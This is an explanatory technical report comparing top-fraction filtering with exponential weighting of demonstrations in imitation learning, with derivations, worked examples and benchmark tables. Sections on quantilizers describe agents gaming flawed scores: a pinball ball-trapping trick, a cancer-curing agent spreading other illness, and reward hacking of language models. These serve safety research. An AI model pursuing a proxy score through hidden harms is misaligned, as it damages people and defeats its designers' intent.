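# Top-fraction filtering and exponential weighting of demonstrations

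## Two ways to imitate the better part of human behaviour

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of someone doing it, called demonstrations. These might be recordings of a person steering a robot arm, the moves of human players in a video game, or people's written answers to questions. A system that copies its demonstrations faithfully will also copy the mistakes in them, and will do about as well as the demonstrators do on average.

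If each demonstration also has a score, the system can beat that average by copying the good demonstrations more than the bad ones. Two simple rules do this. A top-fraction filter keeps the best-scoring fraction of the demonstrations, weights them equally and discards the rest. Exponential weighting keeps every demonstration and weights each one in proportion to the exponential of its score.

Roboticists use both kinds of rule. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, covers filtering to the top k% of recorded runs and also a soft version, which multiplies each action's term in the training objective by a measure of the action's quality. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses filtering as a baseline, fine-tuning a robot policy only on the successes among its 30 attempts at each task. Here the robot is its own demonstrator, which doesn't change the mathematics.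 *TOPReward* (2026) tested soft weighting on real robots, with 50 demonstrations, some possibly clumsy, for each of six tasks. Steps that made more progress got more weight, and the resulting robots did better on all six tasks than robots trained by plain imitation.

### Cloning with weights

Let a be one behaviour, which may be a single action, a sequence of actions (a trajectory) or a written answer. The demonstration distribution μ(a) is the probability of a in the data, and the score U(a) is the number used to rank or weight it. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards, U may be an immediate reward, a return (the total reward over an episode) or an advantage (how much better an action does than the average action in the same situation). All of these also depend on the situation, but the formulas are easier to read without it.

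The standard way to imitate is behavioural cloning. A model assigns a probability π(a) to each behaviour, and training adjusts the model to maximize

Σ log π(aᵢ)

over the demonstrations a₁, …, aₙ. This is maximum likelihood: training searches for the model under which the observed behaviour is most probable. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is the same procedure, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out, with a prompt as the situation and a response as the behaviour.

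Both rules for favouring better demonstrations change this objective in one place. They put a weight in front of each term:

Σ w(aᵢ) log π(aᵢ)

A demonstration with weight 3 counts as if it appeared three times in the data, and one with weight 0 counts as if it were missing. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole family of methods as different choices of weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives plain cloning. A step function that assigns 1 to good actions and 0 to bad ones gives a filter, and exp(U/T) gives exponential weighting. Filtering is therefore a form of weighting, and *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes keeping the top 10% of trajectories as a "hard weighting mechanism".

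If the weights are scaled to average 1 over the demonstration distribution μ, each weight is also a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a behaviour is after reweighting than in the demonstrations. With this scaling, the products w(a)μ(a) add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. With plenty of data, the objective becomes the sum over behaviours of w(a)μ(a) log π(a), which is largest when π(a) = w(a)μ(a), by Gibbs' inequality. An ideal learner therefore ends up with the demonstration probabilities multiplied by the weights, so w = π/μ.

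*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) drops data outright instead of weighting it, partly because Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weighting examples has little effect when the network is large and flexible.

For the top-fraction filter with kept fraction q, the ratio is

w(a) = 1/q if a is in the top fraction q by score, and 0 otherwise.

Sometimes the cut falls in the middle of a behaviour's probability. The definition in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, then gives the behaviour on the border whatever probability is left over. For exponential weighting with temperature T, the ratio is

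w(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(U/T) over the demonstration distribution. Dividing by Z keeps the total probability at 1.

The filter depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score would leave the same demonstrations selected. Exponential weighting depends on the gaps between scores, measured in units of T. Scoring T points higher multiplies a behaviour's weight by e, about 2.7. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the normalising constant Z cancels it, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving T.

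The papers' notation differs from this report's. Wang and colleagues write β for T, but Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, write β for 1/T. A quantile of 0.9 in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' paper means q = 0.1.

Many reinforcement learning papers filter by a fixed threshold instead of a fixed fraction, keeping every action whose estimated advantage is above zero. In any one situation this is still a top-fraction filter, but q depends on the data. Grigsby and Qi found that in a typical task more than half of the dataset had negative estimated advantage, and in some cases as much as 90%, so q ranged from a little under a half to about a tenth.

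### Ten demonstrations

Suppose ten equally likely demonstrations have scores from 1 to 10. The table compares exponential weighting at T = 2 with a filter that keeps the top 20%.

| Score | μ | π, top 20% | w, top 20% | π, T = 2 | w, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 39.6% | 3.96 |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 24.0% | 2.40 |
| 8 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 14.6% | 1.46 |
| 7 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 8.8% | 0.88 |
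| 6 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 5.4% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.04 |

The filter splits all the probability between the top two demonstrations, making each five times as likely as before. It treats a 9 and a 10 the same but excludes an 8 entirely. Under exponential weighting, each extra point multiplies the probability by the same factor, e^(1/2) or about 1.65. More than a third of the probability stays outside the top two, and the worst demonstration still turns up about once in 230 draws. The average score rises from 5.5 to 9.5 with the filter and to about 8.5 with exponential weighting. A lower temperature would have raised the second figure, so the gap doesn't show that the filter is the better rule.

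### Measuring the move, and what the score misses

The column of ratios is a complete record of how far a rule has moved from the demonstrations, but a theorem or a training constraint needs a single number. The most common one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average of log w over behaviour drawn from π:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log w(a)

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. One can read it as the evidence that a typical sample gives an observer trying to tell the reweighted behaviour from the original. It is zero when the two are identical.

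An average can hide a few very large ratios. The Rényi divergences are a family that brings them out by degrees:

D_α(π‖μ) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ μ(a) w(a)^α

Raising w to a higher power α before averaging gives large ratios more weight. As α approaches 1, the formula gives the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity, it gives the log of the largest ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the value never falls as α rises.

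They also work out a special case that fits the filter exactly. If π is μ restricted to some set of behaviours, the divergence is minus the log of the set's probability under μ, whatever the order α. A filter that keeps 20% is therefore log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the demonstrations at every order. With exponential weighting at T = 2, the divergence varies with the order. In the ten-demonstration example it is 0.64 nats at order 1, 0.91 at order 2 and 1.38 in the limit of infinite order, where it equals the log of the largest ratio of π to μ.

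The distance from the demonstrations matters because scores leave things out. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of a behaviour, a harm that the score does not measure. Carey gives an example from the video game Video Pinball, where a player can run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. If the designer wants a high score without that trick, then U is the in-game score and c is a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped. (Carey's own term is "implicit reward", which here is the same quantity with a minus sign.)

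Reweighting multiplies each behaviour's contribution to the average hidden cost by its ratio w. Suppose that in the example the demonstration with score 10 earned its score by a trick of this kind, with c = 1, and that the other nine are harmless. The average hidden cost is 0.1 in the demonstrations, 0.5 after the filter and about 0.4 after exponential weighting. Neither rule uses c, and the cost grew because the harmful behaviour also scored well.

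### The two ends of the scale

Each rule has one parameter, and at one extreme both become plain imitation. The filter keeps every demonstration when q = 1, and the exponential weights all tend to 1 as T goes to infinity.

The two methods also converge at the other extreme. Carey points out that as q shrinks towards zero, the filter picks only the best action that the demonstrators ever take. Exponential weighting approaches the same result more gradually as T falls. In the example, the demonstration with score 10 has 63% of the probability at T = 1, 86% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.25.

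No temperature makes exponential weighting reproduce the top 20% filter. The filter makes scores of 9 and 10 equally likely and an 8 impossible. Under exponential weighting, the odds of a 10 against a 9 are e^(1/T), the same as the odds of a 9 against an 8. Lowering T far enough to get rid of the 8 therefore also gets rid of the 9.

*Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models that plan for teams of robots, incorrectly states that exponential weighting with a small enough temperature becomes a binary filter that keeps the actions with positive advantage. Its proof shows only that the weights of actions with negative advantage go to zero. The weights of actions with positive advantage grow without bound at different rates, so after normalization the largest weight approaches 100%. In the example, the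 binary filter would keep the five demonstrations above the average of 5.5 and give each of them 20% of the weight, while exponential weighting at T = 0.25 gives 98% to one of them. The error matters little for the method, because the paper argues separately that cloning the filtered data improves the policy.

The claim does hold for many working implementations, but because programmers usually cap the weights to keep training stable, not because of the limit itself. At a low temperature, every action with a positive advantage reaches the cap. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that capped exponential weights come to resemble a hard threshold, as do Grigsby and Qi.

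### Where the rules came from

Peters and Schaal (2007) brought exponential weighting to robotics in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. They wanted robot arms to learn control without an accurate physical model of the arm. They extended Dayan and Hinton's 1997 framework, which treats rewards as if they were probabilities. Because probabilities cannot be negative, they used an exponential, which turns any reward into a positive number.

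Quantilizers address a different worry, the danger of agents that maximize a score outright. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed them as an alternative in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and samples from the top fraction q. The base distribution can be the actions a human would be likely to take. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, illustrates the danger with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

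*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the return in the exponent with the advantage. It derived the weights from the explicit problem of improving on μ as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence under a limit.

Taylor's problem has the same form but a different constraint. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* states it as a limit on the largest likelihood ratio. If no behaviour may become more than t times as probable as it was, keeping the top 1/t gives the highest average score. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether one wants to limit the average log-ratio or the largest ratio while raising the score.

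## The case for a hard cutoff

Taylor's argument for the filter starts from the problem that an agent maximizing a flawed score will choose whatever scores best, even if no person would try it. MIRI's example is a system assigned to cure cancer, which could reduce cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. People almost never act this way, so the plan has a tiny probability in a base distribution of human actions, and a quantilizer multiplies that probability by at most 1/q. With q = 0.01, something a person would do once in a billion tries comes up at most once in ten million.

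The same reasoning helps with a known weakness of satisficing, the older idea of an agent that accepts any result above a set standard. Such an agent might build a maximizer and hand it the job, since a maximizer would easily meet the standard. A quantilizer could do this too, but at most 1/q times as often as the people it imitates. MIRI acknowledges that all of this depends heavily on the choice of base distribution.

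Taylor's agent has to rank every action it could take, and LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Carey's restatement for imitation learning is much easier to build because it needs only a set of scored, recorded demonstrations to filter and clone. Carey trusts the result because teachers convey their wishes through both the score and the demonstrations, so anything they leave out of the score should at least appear in the demonstrations. Carey adds that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) had independently arrived at the same rule in a planning system, where the score was the performance predicted by a learned model of the world.

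### The highest score under a cap

Taylor's problem caps every likelihood ratio at 1/q, which also keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times its original level. The designer wants the highest expected score that the cap allows:

maximize Σ μ(a) w(a) U(a), subject to 0 ≤ w(a) ≤ 1/q and Σ μ(a) w(a) = 1.

An exchange argument shows why the top-fraction filter maximizes expected score under the cap. Suppose a distribution obeys the cap but gives positive probability to some behaviour b while a higher-scoring behaviour a is still below its cap. Moving a small amount of probability ε from b to a raises the expected score by ε(U(a) − U(b)). The total is still 1, and the cap still holds if ε is small enough, so the original distribution was not the best one. So in the best distribution, a behaviour has positive probability only if every higher-scoring behaviour is at its cap. The only way to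 achieve this is to fill each behaviour to its cap, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probability runs out.

The exchange argument assumes that a best distribution exists. A short calculation avoids that assumption and deals with ties as well. Let w* be the filter's ratios, w any other ratios that obey the cap, and t the score at the cutoff. Consider the sum

Σ μ(a) (w*(a) − w(a)) (U(a) − t).

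No term in the sum is negative. Above the cutoff, w* equals the cap, so neither bracket is negative. Below the cutoff, w* is zero, so neither bracket is positive and their product is at least zero. At the cutoff, the second bracket is zero. Both sets of ratios average 1 over the demonstrations, so the parts containing t cancel, and the sum equals the filter's expected score minus the other distribution's. The filter's expected score is therefore at least as high as the other distribution's.

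Behaviours that tie at the cutoff add nothing to this sum. The filter can divide the leftover probability among them in any way that respects the cap, and Carey, following Taylor, puts them in an arbitrary order. With the ten demonstrations scored from 1 to 10 and q = 0.25, the cap is 4. The 10 and the 9 get 40% each, which leaves 20% for the 8. If the demonstration that scored 7 had also scored 8, the two could share that 20% in any proportion.

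Exponential weighting at T = 2 gives the top demonstration a ratio of 3.96, but the average score can be raised without exceeding that ratio. The demonstration with score 9 has a probability of 24.0%, and a cap of 3.96 allows it 39.6%. Raising it to that limit uses all the probability from scores 1 to 6 and part of the probability from score 7. The rest of score 7's probability goes to score 8, which ends up with 20.8%. These changes raise the average score from 8.5 to 9.2 and leave the largest ratio unchanged.

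The filter does better in this comparison under the constraint that favors it. Measured by KL divergence, its distribution is 1.24 nats from the demonstrations, compared with 0.64 nats for the exponential weights. One commenter on Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) points out that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimizer is the best solution to some worst-case problem. The case for a method therefore depends on whether the designer faces that problem.

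Risk analysts solve the same problem with losses in place of scores. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. It is also the highest average loss an adversary could cause by reweighting the outcomes without raising any outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves this for an adversary who tampers with the probabilities in a multi-step decision problem. The adversary's best weights have the same form as the filter's. They are at the cap for losses above a threshold and zero for losses below it, with the remaining probability at the threshold, as *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) sets out.

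The filter's expected score is therefore the CVaR of the upper tail of the scores, and results about CVaR carry over. One is a formula for the expected score that requires no sorting: it is the minimum, over all values of t, of

t + (1/q) · (the average of max(U − t, 0) over μ).

In the ten-demonstration example with q = 0.2, setting t = 9 gives 9 + 0.1/0.2 = 9.5, which matches the filter's average. By CVaR theory, if scores are never negative, the average after filtering is at most 1/q times the average before. For example, when demonstrators succeed 1% of the time, filtering with q = 0.1 can raise the success rate to at most 10%. The cap therefore limits the benefits of filtering as well as the hidden harms.

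### A cutoff for each situation

A filter on whole recordings can keep bad moves that happen to sit in a good recording. It can also favour recordings that started from an easy position. Quantile filtered imitation learning (QFIL), the method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, instead compares each recorded action with the other actions that the demonstrators might have taken in the same situation s. It has four steps:

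1. Train a model of the demonstrators, μ̂(a|s), by ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. Train an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards discounted.
3. For each recorded situation, draw 100 actions from μ̂ and compute Q̂ for each of them. Set the cutoff at the value that a fraction q of the 100 exceed.
4. Clone the recorded actions whose Q̂ is above the cutoff for their situation, and ignore the rest.

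The third step needs a model of the demonstrators because a robot's recordings seldom contain exactly the same situation twice, so there is usually no other recorded action to rank against. Actions sampled from the model serve as the alternatives, but they are used only to set the cutoff. The final policy trains only on recorded actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider this a safety advantage when the demonstrators are known to behave safely and untried actions could be dangerous.

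The simplest choice for the second step is to estimate the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour, using the action they took next at each point. The whole procedure then runs once. In a repeated version, the algorithm estimates the value of the new policy, filters the data again with those estimates, and keeps alternating between estimating and filtering.

With accurate estimates, QFIL keeps about a fraction q of the actions in every situation. A filter that keeps every action with positive advantage does not control this fraction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare QFIL with two related methods. One, a variant from Wang and colleagues, uses the best of m sampled actions as its cutoff, which works roughly like a quantile with q = 1/m. The other, BAIL, estimates an upper envelope of the returns in the data and may reject every action recorded in a situation where that envelope is too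 high.

Filtering each action separately weakens the link to Taylor's argument, because the cap of 1/q applies to whatever the filter ranks. If Carey's version ranks whole recordings with q = 0.1, no course of events becomes more than ten times as probable. If QFIL ranks single actions with the same q, the ratios multiply, so a course of events with ten decisions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as probable. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

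### Working with ranks

Both versions use only the order of the scores, which protects them from some scoring errors. Suppose a fault changes the top score in the ten-demonstration example from 10 to 20. The filter still selects the same two demonstrations, but exponential weighting at T = 2 raises the top demonstration's share from 40% to 99%.

Ranks give much less protection when the error changes the order. If the fault turned the 3 into a 20, the filter would give that poor demonstration half of the probability. The share would still be half if the fault turned the 3 into a million, whereas exponential weighting would already give the demonstration 98% at a score of 20.

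The optimality result also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a fraction p of the demonstrations score above some level x. Under the cap, a distribution can put at most min(p/q, 1) of its probability above x. The filter reaches this limit at every level simultaneously, so it maximizes the average of any increasing function of the score, including the score itself. A designer who is sure that a higher score is better can therefore use the filter without knowing how much better.

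The kept fraction is also easy to interpret. With 10,000 recorded steps and q = 0.1, about 1,000 remain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that practitioners usually have a decent sense of how much data a cloning problem needs, so they can choose q accordingly. A smaller q brings the clone closer to the best actions but leaves fewer examples, so chance affects the result more. Adjusting a temperature involves the same trade-off, but the amount of data it effectively leaves depends on how widely the scores spread.

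Finally, the filter's weights cannot become extremely large, so they don't need the cap that programmers usually put on exponential weights. Brandfonbrener and colleagues clipped the weights at 100 in their comparison runs with exponential weighting. At the lowest temperature they tried, T = 0.1, an action's weight reaches that limit once its advantage passes 0.46.

### A bare pass and an outstanding result

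The drawback of using ranks is that the filter ignores how much better one demonstration is than another. Suppose the top demonstration in the example scored 1,000, with the other scores unchanged. A top 20% filter would still split its probability evenly between the 1,000 and the 9, for an average of 504.5. Exponential weighting at T = 2 would put nearly all the probability on the 1,000. If that score is accurate, the filter misses almost half of the available gain.

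A defender of the filter can reply that the outstanding demonstration already gets five times its original probability, the most any rule could give it under that cap, and that a designer who trusts the score enough to want more can choose a smaller q. This reply works for designers who want a cap because they worry about hidden costs or doubt the score, but those without these concerns have little reason to accept the loss.

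Another weakness is the abrupt change at the cutoff. If the scores are noisy, demonstrations near the cutoff are kept or dropped by chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues mention a compromise in which each action's advantage is measured relative to the quantile cutoff and then exponentially weighted. This requires tuning both q and T.

### Cutting off the top as well

If a score is least reliable for extreme behaviour, concentrating on the top of the ranking may be a mistake. Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked why a quantilizer shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a proxy score that matched the true reward except in the top percentiles, where the researchers deliberately made it wrong. The harm from optimizing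 the proxy depended on how far it departed from the true reward. Because the errors at the top were built in, the experiment doesn't show whether any particular score has them.

Under Taylor's assumptions, removing the highest-scoring demonstrations makes filtering worse. Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles keeps 9% of the demonstrations, so the largest ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 while the average score falls. A band from the 89th to the 99th percentile would keep the ratio at 10 but still lower the average. Taylor assumes only that the score's average error over the base distribution is small, which gives no reason to distrust the top 1% more than the next 1%. In the worst case, the error falls on the behaviours with the largest ratio, whatever their scores.

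Gillen shows that a different assumption can change the answer. Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over each policy's true value and a guarantee that this distribution is accurate on average for ordinary policies. The guarantee weakens as the agent concentrates its choices. The agent looks for the mix of policies with the highest worst-case value across all the true values consistent with the guarantee. In Gillen's numerical examples, the solution is often an ordinary quantilizer, but it leaves out the policies with the highest estimated values when those estimates are too noisy.

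*AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the AI Safety Camp research programme, works through cases in which the agent knows exactly how errors arise. In one case, the true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The errors average zero, but their typical size varies greatly from action to action, with a mean of about 3.3. Actions with scores quite close to zero have a much higher expected true value than those with the highest scores. A very high score can only come from a large error, so it gives almost no information about the action's true value.

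The exchange argument applies to this case unchanged because it works for any quantity. If a designer can estimate the expected true value at each score, the best distribution under the cap keeps the top fraction q ranked by that estimate. If the estimate rises with the score and then falls, the kept fraction is a band that excludes the highest scores and has hard edges on both sides. Cutting off the top is therefore the same filter applied to a corrected score. A commenter on Gillen's post gives a similar heuristic argument that Gillen's solution must always be an evenly scaled-up part of the base distribution.

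The correction is hard to get right. The AI Safety Camp group found that an agent with mistaken beliefs about the errors can run into the original problem again by exploiting its own corrected estimate. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* calls the cut a plausible improvement but says that proving it would probably take many extra assumptions about the score or the base distribution. An ordinary filter needs no theory of where the score fails, which is the main reason to keep the highest-scoring demonstrations when nobody has such a theory.

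Altair also asked why the agent should sample at all, when it could take the action at the 99th percentile. A cap on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one prevents this. Putting all the probability on one of the ten demonstrations makes it ten times as likely as before, and with a million equally likely actions the ratio would be a million. The AI Safety Camp group agrees that an agent with correct beliefs about the errors should choose a single best action, so the case for sampling depends on the agent lacking such beliefs.

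Another reply to Altair is that the cut is acceptable for modest jobs such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and most of the danger lies in freak cases above it. Curing cancer is different because it requires something that people rarely or never do. A system could chain together a hundred actions that are each at the 99th percentile, but the resulting plan would be far outside the human range, and the quantilizer's guarantee would no longer cover it.

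## The case for exponential weighting

Under Taylor's cap, a designer can raise a behaviour's probability freely up to a limit and not at all beyond it. Exponential weighting suits a designer who would rather pay a steady price for moving away from the demonstrations. If the price is T points of score per nat of KL divergence, the problem is to

maximize Σ π(a) U(a) − T · KL(π‖μ).

The solution is π*(a) = μ(a) exp(U(a)/T) / Z, where Z is again the average of exp(U/T) over the demonstrations. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a proof that needs only algebra. It starts by writing U(a) as T log exp(U(a)/T) and spelling out the KL divergence:

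T Σ π(a) log exp(U(a)/T) − T Σ π(a) log [π(a) / μ(a)]

= T Σ π(a) log [μ(a) exp(U(a)/T) / π(a)]

= T Σ π(a) log [Z π*(a) / π(a)]

= T log Z − T · KL(π‖π*).

The second line combines the two logarithms, and the third uses the definition of π*. In the last line, Z comes out of the sum because it is a constant and the probabilities add up to 1. Only the final term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only maximizer.

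Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from a more general identity and states that it requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite if the set of demonstrations is finite or the score has an upper limit.

The last line of the proof also shows exactly how much any other rule loses. The best achievable value is T log Z, and a different distribution π falls short of it by T · KL(π‖π*). In the example of ten demonstrations scored from 1 to 10, with T = 2, the best value is 7.25. Plain cloning has an average score of 5.5 and no distance penalty, so it loses 1.75. The top 20% filter averages 9.5, but its distance penalty of 2 × 1.61 reduces its value to 6.28, a loss of 0.97. Keeping the top 40% is the best filter for T = 2, and it still loses 0.58.

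A similar identity holds for tasks with many steps. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that a policy (a rule for choosing actions in each situation) falls short of the best policy by T times the sum of its KL divergences from that policy, averaged over the situations it reaches. The best policy weights actions by their long-run value minus the penalty for later departures from the demonstrations.

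### A budget in nats

A designer may prefer to fix the distance instead of its price:

maximize Σ π(a) U(a), subject to KL(π‖μ) ≤ ε.

The solution is exponential weighting again, with T chosen so that the divergence equals ε, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) sets out. This follows from the result with a fixed price. Let π* be the exponential distribution that uses the whole budget, T its temperature and Ū(π) the average score under π. Since π* is the best choice at price T, every other π satisfies

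Ū(π) ≤ Ū(π*) − T · (ε − KL(π‖μ)).

For any π within the budget, the bracket is zero or positive, so its average score cannot be higher than that of π*.

In this version T is a Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable average score rises as the limit loosens. Exponential weighting at T = 2 uses 0.64 nats in the example, and allowing another 0.01 nats would raise the average score by about 0.02. Raising the limit above log 10, or 2.30 nats, has no effect because the top demonstration can already have all the probability.

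Defenders of exponential weighting can therefore say that no other rule gets a higher score from the same number of nats. Dymetman proves the converse too: among all distributions with a given average score, the exponential one is closest to μ. Any other π with the same average satisfies

KL(π‖μ) = KL(π*‖μ) + KL(π‖π*),

so it pays for the distance that π* covers and for its own distance from π* as well. The top 20% filter is no exception, and some exponential distribution matches its average of 9.5 for fewer nats.

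Like the filter's optimality under a cap, this result matters only to a designer who wants to limit that particular measure of distance.

### Rewards as probabilities

The exponential formula is much older than its use in imitation. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman traces its arrival in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and finds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The formula also describes the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well under a model of human preferences, with a KL penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point.

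Peters and Schaal took a different route in 2007, with no limit on divergence. They wanted to raise the sum of π(aᵢ) u(rᵢ) over sampled actions, where rᵢ is the reward and u turns it into a positive number. They used expectation maximization, a statistical method that replaces a difficult objective with a lower bound and improves the bound in steps. For any positive weights vᵢ that add up to 1, Jensen's inequality gives

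log Σ π(aᵢ) u(rᵢ) ≥ Σ vᵢ log [π(aᵢ) u(rᵢ) / vᵢ].

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Choose the weights that make the two sides equal for the current policy. When the actions are samples from that policy, this means weighting each one in proportion to u(rᵢ).
2. Hold the weights fixed and find the policy that maximizes Σ vᵢ log π(aᵢ).

The second step is weighted behavioural cloning. The exponential was only one way to keep u(r) positive. Peters and Schaal note that a linear rescaling would be enough if rewards had fixed limits, but their rewards had none because the penalty grew with the square of the motor command.

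The paper gives the exponential as τ exp(−τr) for positive r. Smaller values of r get more weight, so r works as a cost in that formula. With U = −r and T = 1/τ, the formula is exponential weighting up to a constant factor. After each round, the algorithm resets T to the weighted average cost, so the weighting becomes sharper as the robot improves. In a one-dimensional test problem, learning was four times faster with this adjustment than with a fixed transformation.

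Expectation maximization explains why cloning with weights improves a policy, but it does not require the weights to be exponential. The exponential form comes from the KL problem. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) studies a version that uses the return as the weight, and proves convergence for policies that can represent any distribution. In the ten-demonstration example, weighting by return would make the top demonstration only 1.8 times as likely as before.

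Peters and Kober (2009) called the approach reward-weighted imitation and compared it to the way people learn motor skills, by imitating their own successful attempts more strongly than the others. But in their experiments, reward-weighted regression did worse than the four other methods on two benchmark movement tasks that lasted many steps. They concluded that it did not extend well beyond problems with immediate rewards. The best of the five methods, PoWER, also weights trials by their returns, but it varies its exploration with the situation instead of adding independent noise at every step. Using PoWER, a real robot arm learned to swing a ball on a string into a cup after about 75 rounds of practice, starting from a human demonstration.

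### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng and colleagues started from the KL problem and asked how much a new policy π could improve on the policy μ that produced the data. The improvement equals the advantage of π's actions, averaged over the situations π reaches. Those situations depend on π, which makes the problem hard to solve, so Peng and colleagues averaged over the situations in the data instead. This approximation is accurate only while π stays close to μ. The KL limit keeps π close, so it is useful even to a designer who trusts the score completely.

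For a situation s, with A(s, a) the advantage of action a, the solution is

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/T) / Z(s).

Each situation now has its own normalizer Z(s). Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) approximates this solution by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the results to a store of recent experience. Later rounds reuse this store, a technique called experience replay.
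2. Train a value baseline V(s) by ordinary regression, so that it predicts the return that usually follows from situation s.
3. Take each recorded action's return R minus V(s) as its advantage, and train the policy on the recorded actions with weights exp((R − V(s))/T).

The last step projects π* onto a neural network. A network with limited parameters usually cannot match π* exactly, so it is trained to come as close as it can by minimizing KL(π*‖π_θ), where π_θ is the network's policy. This divergence is an average over π*, which is the reweighted data, so training needs only the recorded actions. *AWAC* (2020), which presents a close relative of AWR that estimates advantages differently, points out that the opposite direction, KL(π_θ‖π*), would require a separate model of the demonstrators.

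However, the opposite direction, KL(π_θ‖π*), measures the loss in the regret identity. Both divergences are zero when the network matches π*, but an imperfect fit can score better on one than on the other. Minimizing KL(π*‖π_θ) mainly penalizes the network for missing behaviour that π* favours. A limited network may respond by spreading its probability widely, including over actions that π* almost rules out.

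### What the 2019 changes were worth

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with reward-weighted regression (RWR) and soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading method at the time, on simulated robots learning to move. The table gives average final returns over five training runs.

| Task | RWR | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 181 | 5067 | 5909 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 406 | 5813 | 5805 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4996 | 8048 |

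The gap between the first two columns is large, but both methods use exponential weights, so it can't show whether the exponential itself helps. Peng and colleagues also removed AWR's other components one at a time and found that experience replay and the value baseline mattered most. The gap also varied by task. When simulated characters had to copy recorded motions, AWR scored 0.78 on a humanoid cartwheel and RWR scored 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, but both scored 0.86 on a trotting dog.

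In another experiment, closer to imitation, AWR learned only from a fixed set of a million steps recorded from an already trained policy. It matched or beat that policy.

### Using all the data

Exponential weighting gives a recording scored 10 more weight than one scored 9, and it keeps some examples of every recorded situation. Filtering out whole recordings can leave the learner with no examples of how to act in situations that appear only in mediocre recordings.

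The lowest-scoring data may still contribute very little. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a system that won the online round of a garment-folding competition for robots. The system samples video frames with probability proportional to the exponential of their advantage, limited to between −2 and 2, instead of putting weights in the training objective. A frame at the bottom of this range comes up about 1/55 as often as one at the top, so the system almost never loads it. Secondary predictions, such as whether a fold succeeded, should describe the original data, so the system has to undo the reweighting for them.

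Picking examples this way also has a statistical advantage. Many programs instead draw a small batch of examples at random and scale the weights to add up to 1 within it. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the resulting estimate of the intended objective is biased, and noisier than one from sampling the reweighted data directly. For example, a batch of poor demonstrations gets the same total weight as a batch of excellent ones.

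### Units and the meaning of T

Exponential weighting depends on the gaps between scores, so it suits scores measured in minutes saved or parts assembled better than star ratings, where the step from four to five may not equal the step from one to two. For example, with scores from 1 to 10 and T = 2, squaring the scores raises the odds of the top demonstration against the next one from 1.65 to more than 13,000.

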